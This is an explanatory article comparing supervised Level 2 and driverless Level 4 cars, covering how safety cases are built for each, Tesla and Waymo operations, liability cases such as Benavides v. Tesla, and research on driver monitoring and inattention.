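# Supervised (Level 2) and driverless (Level 4) cars: how the safety case for each is made, and whether Level 4 conflict rates are already low

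## What the human and the machine each do at Level 2 and Level 4

Driving automation is hardware and software that continuously does part or all of the driving of a road vehicle, rather than intervening briefly in an emergency. Engineers and regulators sort it into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which the engineering association SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and has to step in when something goes wrong. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within set conditions, and no human needs to watch. Private buyers get Level 2 as a feature in an otherwise ordinary car. The public mostly encounters Level 4 in robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

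Level 2 and Level 4 cars need different proof of safety. A Level 2 safety claim covers the driver and the machine together, so the machine can be quite bad at some things as long as the driver reliably compensates. In a Level 4 car, nobody on board compensates for the machine's failures, so the claim has to rest on the machine and the company that runs it. If near misses are already rare in driverless cars, it is also hard to show that they have become rarer.

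### A commute in a Level 2 car

A commuter lives in a suburb and works downtown, with ten miles of freeway in between. On the streets near her house, she does all the driving herself. Her car may have automatic emergency braking, which brakes briefly when a collision is close, but she remains the driver throughout. SAE excludes such features from its definition of driving automation because they act only momentarily.

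On the freeway, a driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane centering, which follows the lane markings. Koopman's *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* describes this pair as a common form of Level 2. The car now steers, accelerates and brakes. Its sensors detect lane lines and the vehicle in front, and perhaps much more, but they can't detect everything on the road, so the driver has to keep watching all of it.

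As Koopman points out, a Level 2 system does not have to warn its supervisor of a problem, since noticing the problem is the supervisor's job. If a ladder is lying in the lane, the car may brake for it or may drive straight at it, possibly without an alarm. In the second case, the supervisor must see the ladder and steer round it. She may also need to take the wheel at roadworks where cones cut across the painted lines.

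If a camera fails, a Level 2 driver has to take over steering and speed immediately, with no handover period. SAE International gives a similar example for a feature that only steers, which shows a fault message and switches itself off at the same moment, leaving the driver to steer. If the car itself has a problem that requires stopping, the Level 2 driver has to find a gap in the traffic and stop on the shoulder. Otherwise, she keeps driving by hand, as she would have done anyway after leaving the freeway.

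Even if she had spent those ten miles looking at her phone, she would still have been the driver in SAE's scheme, because the design of the feature determines a person's role, regardless of how well the person performs it. SAE International's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), says that you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of J3016, gives a rule of thumb that is easier to remember: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

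### The same commute in a Level 4 robotaxi

On another day she orders a robotaxi. Before the car entered service, the company that runs it checked that it was fit to drive and engaged the system. She sits in the back. The car steers and controls its speed, as her own car did, but its sensors and software also do all the watching and responding. When the ladder appears, the system has to detect it and either stop or go round, without help from anyone in the car.

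The software will be unable to handle some situations that are not dangerous. SAE International describes a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. At unexpected roadworks, the same person might send the car a new path around the cones. SAE calls this remote assistance, because the human gives advice while the car continues to do the driving. It does not count remote driving, in which a distant human steers and brakes in real time, as automation.

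If one of a Level 4 car's computers fails, a backup takes over, and the car switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. The passenger does not need to do anything and could be asleep. The car must also stop itself if it is about to leave the conditions its makers designed it for, for instance because of thick fog. It may not always reach the shoulder, and SAE's definition allows it to stop in its own path. For a failure that disables the driving system altogether, SAE describes a separate vehicle function that brings the car to a controlled stop where it is.

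### The terms that SAE uses for these roles

The *dynamic driving task* is all the moment-to-moment work of driving. SAE lists steering, controlling speed, detecting, recognising and responding to what is on the road, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include choosing a destination or deciding when to travel, so a passenger who tells a robotaxi where to go is not driving. The human and the machine divide the task at Level 2, and the machine does all of it at Level 4. A system that can do the whole task, at Level 3 or above, is called an *automated driving system*, or ADS.

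The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in, such as road type, location, speed, weather and time of day. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 2 features also have a domain, and Koopman gives the example of daylight driving on well-marked highways. The levels differ in who keeps the car within its domain. SAE makes the Level 2 driver responsible for judging when it is appropriate to switch the feature on or off. A Level 4 system must engage only within its domain and must handle leaving it without human help.

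*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car leaves its design domain. The commuter was responsible for fallback in her own car, while the system was responsible for it in the robotaxi. SAE treats fallback as a separate ability from driving, which is useful because software that handles ordinary traffic well may be unable to handle the loss of a sensor. Fallback ends either with the human driving on or with the car in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car can be in a minimal risk condition and still be unsafe, for example when it has stopped in a live freeway lane.

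At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task, but a person must stay ready to take over within seconds of an alert or an obvious fault.

SAE's 2021 edition calls Level 2 "partial", Level 4 "high" and Level 5 "full" driving automation. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human could, while a Level 4 system is only claimed to drive itself within a restricted domain. People often describe Level 4 as full automation too, and Koopman writes of "fully automated (Level 4)" systems, so readers should check which level is meant.

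On 20 September 2026, SAE International published a new edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, whose short descriptions of the levels no longer use "partial", "high" or "full". Level 2 is now driver support for steering and speed that needs continual supervision. Level 4 is "Automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". The level numbers remain, as does the principle that a system's design determines the roles of the human and the machine. SAE International also states that J3016 is not a safety standard. A level specifies which jobs are assigned to the machine but not how well it does them, so a Level 4 classification is not evidence that a car is safe.

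### What a safety case is

Evidence of safety needs structure before anyone can judge it, and that structure is usually a safety case. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks its main claim into smaller points that someone can check, explains why the claim holds if those points do, and gives evidence for each point.

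Suppose two parents are deciding whether their nine-year-old can walk to school alone. Their claim is that she can walk this route on school mornings with a risk they are willing to accept. Their argument is that the route has two serious dangers, a busy road and getting lost, and that she can handle both. Their evidence is that one of them followed her at a distance on ten mornings, and each time she waited for a gap in the traffic and made every turn correctly.

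A company might claim that its robotaxis cause no more serious injuries in one city than human drivers would on the same streets. A reviewer of its safety case would ask whether the list of hazards is complete, whether the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive, and whether the claim would still hold if the company moved into a snowier city. For a Level 2 car, the reviewer would also have to ask how likely the driver is to be watching the road when a hazard appears.

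### Crashes, conflicts and rates

Much of the evidence in these arguments consists of counts of crashes or conflicts. In a crash, the car hits another vehicle, a person or an object. A conflict is a near miss, in which two road users are on course to collide unless one of them changes speed or direction. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) towards a van stopped 40 metres ahead will hit it in less than three seconds if nothing changes. If the car brakes hard and stops just short, there has been a conflict but no crash. An analyst has to choose how close to a collision an event must come to count as a conflict, and different choices give different totals for the same traffic.

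Either count must be divided by the distance driven. A fleet with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has a better record than one with 10 crashes in 2 million, because it has 2 crashes per million miles rather than 5. This comparison holds only if both fleets count the same events on similar roads. One company might record every scraped bumper while another records only crashes that police attend, and driving on freeways differs from driving among cyclists and parked cars. A conflict rate also can't be compared directly with a crash rate, because the two measure different events.

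### What is on the road in late 2026

Level 4 service exists in a limited set of cities. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the clear leader in the United States, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). At the start of September it opened driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By 20 October it served 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Stumpf, citing the news site Semafor, put the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October, with plans for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

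Level 2 systems are sold to consumers, who use them wherever they drive. Koopman calls them common in newer high-end cars. The simplest versions follow a lane and keep their distance. More capable ones can also turn at intersections and stop for red lights. The industry informally calls these "Level 2+", though SAE has no such level. A car with these features is still Level 2 if its manufacturer holds the human responsible for supervising it, even though it may look to a bystander as if it does everything a robotaxi does. This is one reason people dispute the levels of particular products.

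## Working out which level a car is at and who answers for its driving

Disputes over a product's level matter because Level 2 and Level 4 need different proof of safety. A thousand cars with attentive human drivers may crash very rarely, but an assessor could learn little from their record about how the software drives alone. The assessor therefore has to establish which kind of car produced the crash figures before looking at them. Four questions are usually enough to establish this.

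1. What did the maker design the human to do?
2. Does anyone have to watch the road while the system drives?
3. Who handles a failure?
4. What has the maker told regulators?

The maker's design comes first because it determines the car's level, however well the car drives. Koopman gives the example of a Level 2 car that crosses a whole country without its driver touching anything. It is still a Level 2 car if the maker meant a human to supervise it, because the maker never promised that it could drive unsupervised. An assessor can't tell what the maker intended from a video of the car in traffic, and needs the owner's manual, the maker's description of the system and the instructions to whoever sits in front.

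Watching means noticing hazards unprompted, and the watcher doesn't have to be in the car. Koopman imagines a company that still calls its system Level 2 when one remote supervisor is watching ten vehicles at once. A remote worker who only responds when a car sends a request is not watching in this sense, even if the requests are frequent.

The test of who handles a failure is what the car would do if its main camera failed at 60 miles per hour and every human involved did nothing. The car is at Level 4 if it would bring itself to a stable stop, and at Level 2 if it was not designed to handle the failure without a human.

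A company has more to lose from a false statement to a regulator than from an optimistic advertisement, so its filings are a useful check on its other statements. Since June 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes. Espeland (2026) explains in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that the order covers automated driving systems at Levels 3 to 5 and, as a separate category, driver assistance at Level 2. A company that files a report therefore has to declare which kind of system it was running.

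The company still declares the level itself, and it has a reason to call its system Level 2 because many state laws apply only from Level 3 upwards. Where the manual, the filings and the advertising disagree, the assessor should judge the safety claim against the job the human actually does.

### Tesla's FSD (Supervised)

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a feature of privately owned Teslas. It can handle turns, junctions and traffic lights, but it is Level 2 because Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

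Tesla's public statements have been less consistent. NHTSA wrote to Tesla asking whether it still stood by the manuals and how it reconciled them with "conflicting public statements". The agency noted that Tesla had earlier assured it that FSD needs an attentive driver, and worried that the company was implying a higher level of autonomy than Level 2. NHTSA treated FSD as dependent on its driver in a separate letter, sent in December 2025 after complaints that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. It asked whether the system's warnings come early enough for a driver to supervise safely and intervene.

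Tesla's crash reports support the same conclusion. On 22 August 2026 a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. The state police said the Tesla's driver lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's report to NHTSA listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla filed the report under the Level 2 rule, which covers fatal crashes where the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The filing is good evidence of the car's level but weak evidence about whether the software or the driver caused the swerve, because a driver can take over or override a system well within 30 seconds.

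### A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver

A company developing a driverless system usually tests it with a trained employee in the driver's seat, ready to brake. The car is at Level 4 even though the employee must watch the road, as a Level 2 driver does, because SAE bases the level on what the maker intends the production feature to do. NHTSA also groups these cars with automated driving systems in its crash reporting.

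A bystander could not tell this car from a Level 2 car, because both have a person who watches and is supposed to intervene. This creates what Koopman calls the "Level 2 loophole", in which a company can develop a robotaxi on public roads, declare it Level 2 because a human is involved, and escape the state rules for autonomous vehicles. He would close the loophole by regulating what the vehicle visibly is. If a company markets a car as a robotaxi and it has no driver or controls inside, he would apply the robotaxi rules, even if a remote supervisor has a steering wheel.

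Even when a test car is correctly classed as Level 4, the safety of other road users depends on the alertness of the employee supervising it, much as it depends on the driver of a Level 2 car. The safety case for the finished product can't rely on that employee, so test miles count towards it only as far as engineers can work out what the car would have done if the employee hadn't braked.

### Tesla's Robotaxi and Cybercab

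The level of Tesla's Robotaxi cars and who answers for their driving have both changed since the service started in Austin in 2025. At first, an employee Tesla calls a safety monitor rode in each car. Tesla filed crashes from that period as crashes of an automated driving system, so it was presenting the cars as above Level 2. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter sharply critical of the company, reports that Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026 and that its cars had covered nearly 2 million miles without them by the end of September.

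Humans can still drive Tesla's robotaxis remotely after the monitors are removed. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* quotes a letter in which Tesla told Senator Edward Markey that remote operators may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" once every other intervention has failed. TechSpot reported that they can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, and can drive at up to 10 miles per hour if the automated system grants them access.

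Some of those operators have crashed. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes a Model Y that stopped on a dead-end street in May. It went onto a grassy slope while a remote operator was helping it out, and the operator then hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour while trying to recover it. In two earlier cases, remote operators drove into a metal fence and a construction barricade. By November, Motorhead had counted five such crashes, three of them after the monitors began to leave.

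Tesla listed its system as "verified engaged" in all five reports, although the narratives describe a human driving. In two of them, it also left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. Anyone who sorted these reports by their data fields alone would blame the software for a human's mistakes. The reports also don't show how often operators take over, because a takeover that prevents a crash produces no crash report. Tesla and the six other companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked for that number all declined to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

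The car can still be Level 4 even if a remote operator sometimes drives it. A Level 4 system may stop and hand over to a human, provided it reaches a safe stop unaided. In four of the five crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The car would be Level 2 if a remote person had to watch it continuously and catch its errors while it was moving. The crash reports don't show whether anyone at Tesla does this, so an assessor should ask the company.

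The Cybercab is a simpler case in one respect, because nobody on board could drive it in the ordinary way. It has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. Tesla itself certified that they meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the US rules for vehicle design and equipment. On the same day, NHTSA opened an audit query into the basis for that certification, including how far it rests on Tesla's judgment that some of the standards don't apply to the car. NHTSA is rewriting several standards with driverless cars in mind, but it insists that the existing ones remain in force until it finishes.

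In autumn 2026, Tesla describes the Cybercab as a Level 4 car, with remote driving as a way to recover it. NHTSA's query was about the certification, so a finding in Tesla's favour would not be evidence that the software drives well.

### A Waymo car that asks for help

Waymo's cars also consult remote staff. Waymo told Markey that these staff never perform the driving task, and that the software can accept or reject their guidance. Electrek points out an exception, in which specially trained staff can make a stuck car creep forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. Waymo says it has never used this function outside training.

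The ratio of remote staff to cars is better evidence of a car's level than the company's description. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars. Nobody can watch 43 roads at once, so the design can't depend on an agent spotting a pedestrian in time. The car is therefore at Level 4.

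The connection delay matters for the same reason. Waymo told Markey's office that the one-way delay averages 150 milliseconds for its agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. A delay that long would seriously hamper someone steering the car remotely, but it hardly matters when an agent is telling a stationary car that the object ahead is an empty bag.

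Incorrect information from a remote agent can still lead to bad driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on such information and passed a school bus displaying its stop sign. The car's level stays the same, because the software was driving and could have rejected the advice. But a Waymo safety claim has to cover the training and judgement of remote agents, even though they never touch the controls. About half of them work overseas and need only a local driving licence.

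### Who pays when a supervised car crashes

SAE's levels define who is driving in an engineering sense. Courts apply their own rules to decide who pays, and a jury can find both that a human was the driver and that the car was defective.

A Florida jury did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, an older Level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Stempel (2026), the verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal crash involving Autopilot.

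In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, and Expert Institute explains that the division of fault reduced Tesla's part to $42.57 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the families.

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Autopilot could operate on a road it was unsuited to, it checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel, without a camera, and its automatic braking responded only to obstacles in the car's own lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Two of these complaints are about what Tesla did to keep a fallible driver within safe limits, which is a large part of any Level 2 safety case.

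Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending as of July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million on the jury's figures. Until the court rules, makers should treat *Benavides* as a warning about what a jury may do, not as settled law.

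### Whether the supervisor is the right person to blame

Koopman argues that Level 2 lets makers leave blame with a person who has little real control. Makers know that people supervise reliable machines badly, so they can predict that some drivers will stop paying attention. A maker that responds to each crash by saying the driver should have been watching is holding the driver to a standard it had reason to expect people to miss.

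Koopman counts sudden swerves and unexpected hard braking as design defects when an ordinary driver, even an attentive one, could not correct them in time. He also objects that blaming one driver does not stop the next from losing attention in the same way, while the maker can change the monitoring, the warnings and the roads on which the system will engage.

A company's marketing can make it harder to argue later that the human was in charge. A 2016 Tesla video, highlighted in *Benavides*, told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the footage later turned out to be staged.

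The makers reply that this gets cause and effect backwards. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) says that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed had he been paying attention. Tesla argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that drivers were reckless long before Autopilot, and that the law requires a maker to build a reasonably safe car, not a foolproof one.

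The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) also argues that the plaintiffs' position would discourage driver assistance. The plaintiffs maintained that the car needed camera monitoring or geographical limits because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. On that reasoning, Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance, and some drivers would have gone without the protection it provides. Extra features also have drawbacks, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

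The reply is strong when the driver has actively overridden the system, as in *Benavides*. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers another such case, a Texas crash in which federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The reply is much weaker when the software makes the error and the driver merely fails to catch it, because Koopman says makers should expect that failure.

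The argument about 2019 technology will also weaken over time. Florida courts judge a design by what was feasible when the car was made, and the Chamber itself observes that cutting-edge features can become commonplace within a few years. A maker that leaves good driver monitoring out of a car built in 2026 can't defend that design by pointing to what other cars lacked in 2019.

### When a company takes the driver's place

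Traffic law relies on punishing drivers, so police who stop an empty robotaxi have nobody to ticket. Under California's AB 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits that driverless fleets need. The law sets no fixed fine for a notice, and the main threat to the company is that the department can restrict or suspend its permit if violations mount up.

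Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and allocates responsibility before a car reaches the road. Under the Act, which doesn't use SAE's levels, a vehicle is travelling autonomously when its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. FSD (Supervised) would fail that test, and so would a robotaxi while a remote operator was driving it out of a dead end.

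Every vehicle the government authorises as self-driving must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Some vehicles will carry a person who can take over, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. While the system is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, so if it runs a red light, the regulator pursues the company. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and becomes responsible for the driving again if the car signals that they must take over and the time allowed runs out. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

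Regulators can fine these companies, order them to fix a problem, or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and it is a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. Under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, the insurer pays the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes, so they don't have to prove a software defect first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the maker.

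Most of the 2024 Act still needs detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027. One provision, aimed at the confusion around Level 2, makes it an offence for a business to market a car in a way that is likely to make people think it can drive itself when it can't.

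## Making the safety case for a supervised Level 2 system

Because a Level 2 safety claim covers the car and its driver together, most of the argument is about whether the driver makes up for the car's errors. Four claims have to hold:

1. The driver is watching the road.
2. She notices the car's errors in time.
3. She can correct them.
4. She uses the system only where it is meant to work.

If one of the first three fails, the driver doesn't catch the error. If the fourth fails, the car makes errors more often than its maker allowed for.

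### Why better software may not make the pair safer

Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one error in 1,000. An error then gets past both once every million miles (1,000 × 1,000). The maker improves the software until it errs once every 10,000 miles. The driver now sees so few errors that she gets bored and misses one in 100. An error still gets past both once every million miles (10,000 × 100).

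| System errs once every | Driver misses | An error goes unhandled once every |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 20 | 200,000 miles |

The rate of unhandled errors is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the driver misses. Cutting the system's error rate tenfold therefore reduces unhandled errors only if that share grows less than tenfold. In the last row it grows fiftyfold, so unhandled errors become five times as frequent as at the start.

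These figures are invented, and real drivers may get careless more slowly than the software improves. The calculation also leaves out the driver's own mistakes, some of which automation may prevent, so it can't show whether Level 2 is safer than driving by hand. It does show that a carmaker can't conclude a car is safer just because its software is better.

The maker also needs to know what share of errors drivers miss, which is hard to measure. If drivers can miss only one error in 1,000, and watching, noticing and correcting contribute equally to the misses, each can fail only about once in 3,000 errors. A driver's average attention is a poor guide to the share she misses, because she may look away on an empty, straight road where she expects no trouble. Once a software update makes errors rarer, figures measured before it are out of date.

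Koopman illustrates the problem with stop signs. A driver whose car stops at only half of them will be ready to brake at every one, or will switch the feature off. If the car has stopped at 999 in a row, he doubts that anyone would be ready to brake at the thousandth.

### How people supervise a machine that rarely fails

Experiments on this problem go back to the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

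In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple flight simulator while monitoring an automated system that dealt with engine faults. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, and about 82% when its reliability varied. Volunteers who only had to monitor the automation did well, so the problem came from combining constant reliability with a competing task. A driver who uses a phone while supervising a Level 2 system is in much the same position.

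The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport crashes, uses this research in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) to conclude that humans are badly suited to monitoring automation.

Google saw the problem after it lent self-driving Lexus cars in 2012 to employees from outside the project, who volunteered to use them on the freeway part of their commutes. The volunteers signed a promise to pay attention the whole time and knew a camera was filming them. Google's monthly project report for October 2015 describes one man who turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, said in 2017 that the company had also filmed people putting on make-up and falling asleep. Google dropped the supervised highway product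 and concentrated on cars that would need no supervisor.

Google published anecdotes from this trial but no rates. The anecdotes are still informative because some volunteers stopped watching the road within weeks, even though they had stronger reasons to behave well than an ordinary buyer does.

Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, measured the change in a 2021 study. Ten of their volunteers drove a Volvo with lane centering for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, and 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate for all drivers, but because the study followed the same people over time, the increase is less likely to be explained by careless drivers choosing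 to use the feature.

The worked example's assumption that a better system gets a worse supervisor also has some direct support. NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues that compared two generations of one automaker's system. The newer generation steered for longer without interruption, and its drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving. This supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show that misses grow as fast as errors fall.

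### Watching the road

Makers usually use driver monitoring to show that drivers are watching the road. Older systems measure the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel, and newer ones use a camera to track the eyes and head. A maker can then report how often drivers look away and how quickly they return their eyes to the road after an alert.

Evidence from driver monitoring fails if the monitor measures something other than attention. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading, and some drivers have hung weights from the wheel to imitate a hand. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report on 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use, notes that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement.

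Cameras are better, but they can still miss plain inattention, as a crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 miles per hour in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 mode, when it hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

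The NTSB reconstructed where the Ford's driver was looking in the last five seconds. He looked at the central screen for four of them, probably to follow directions to a charging station, and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

It did so because Ford's system gave its first alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In principle, a driver could look away for just under five seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road about 4% of the time without ever getting an alert. The San Antonio driver got two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but still spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

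Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a Philadelphia highway and killed both of their drivers. The monitoring system recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. An image from its camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB had a man sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there. The system consistently classed him as looking at the windshield, because its camera was on the steering column and couldn't see what was between the wheel and the road.

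Euro NCAP, the European vehicle-rating programme, sets stricter requirements for a car to earn its top safety ratings. The table compares these requirements with the two Fords, using the NTSB's account of both.

| | Ford Mach-E in the two crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in any 30 |
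| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as watching the road | Must be detected |

After any crash of this kind, an assessor can ask Koopman's two questions: did the monitor detect that the driver wasn't paying enough attention, and did the car then drive more cautiously? In San Antonio, the monitor had detected the driver's inattention twice within half a minute, but the car continued at about 75 miles per hour.

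### Noticing an error in time

At 75 miles per hour, even a driver who is watching the road, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard will travel about 130 metres before stopping. At that speed, the car covers the same distance in just under four seconds. If the driver-monitoring system lets her look away for five seconds, the car can travel farther than that before she begins to react.

Makers usually support this claim with reaction times from simulators and test tracks. Participants know they are being tested, so crash records are a useful check. In 109 of the Autopilot crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

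| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver would have had at least five seconds to respond. In 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA examined drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These figures are good evidence that many Autopilot crashes happened because drivers were inattentive, not because they had too little time to respond. We can't use them to estimate what share of Autopilot's errors drivers miss, because NHTSA's sample excludes drivers who noticed the danger in time to avoid a crash.

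A driver may also see the hazard and do nothing because she expects the car to deal with it. In 2018 Victor and colleagues had 76 people on a test track supervise a car that drove almost perfectly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of them hit it even though they were looking at it, so eye tracking alone would have classed them as good supervisors.

A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 shows how far such trust can go. A Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a highway barrier while its driver was playing a game on his phone. The car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, and he had corrected it and complained about it, but he still trusted it enough to stop watching as he approached the barrier again.

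Drivers can't easily anticipate some errors because the maker hasn't explained them. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors had detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this design because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual didn't mention the limit, so a driver whose car had stopped for queues at 50 miles per hour could reasonably expect it to do the same at 75.

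Koopman distinguishes limits that an ordinary driver can see from those she can't. If a car never stops for red lights, its driver soon learns to brake for them herself. Koopman considers a car that stops for most red lights arguably more dangerous, because its driver can't tell which one it will miss.

Fog and glare can similarly blind the cameras of Tesla's FSD (Supervised) without the driver realising. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, covers nine crashes in reduced visibility. The agency wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asked Tesla how much time passes between the obstruction appearing, the system recognising it, the driver getting an alert and the system switching off. A Level 2 safety case should already include those figures.

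### Correcting the error

The driver must then be able to correct the error. Makers test this on a track by triggering a fault, such as an unwanted pull on the steering, and counting how many participants keep the car in its lane. Under guidance in ISO 26262, an international standard for safety-related vehicle electronics, 20 participants are enough for a basic indication. If all 20 succeed, the maker can be 95% confident that about 86% of drivers would. Showing the same for 99.9% of drivers would take about 3,000 participants with no failures.

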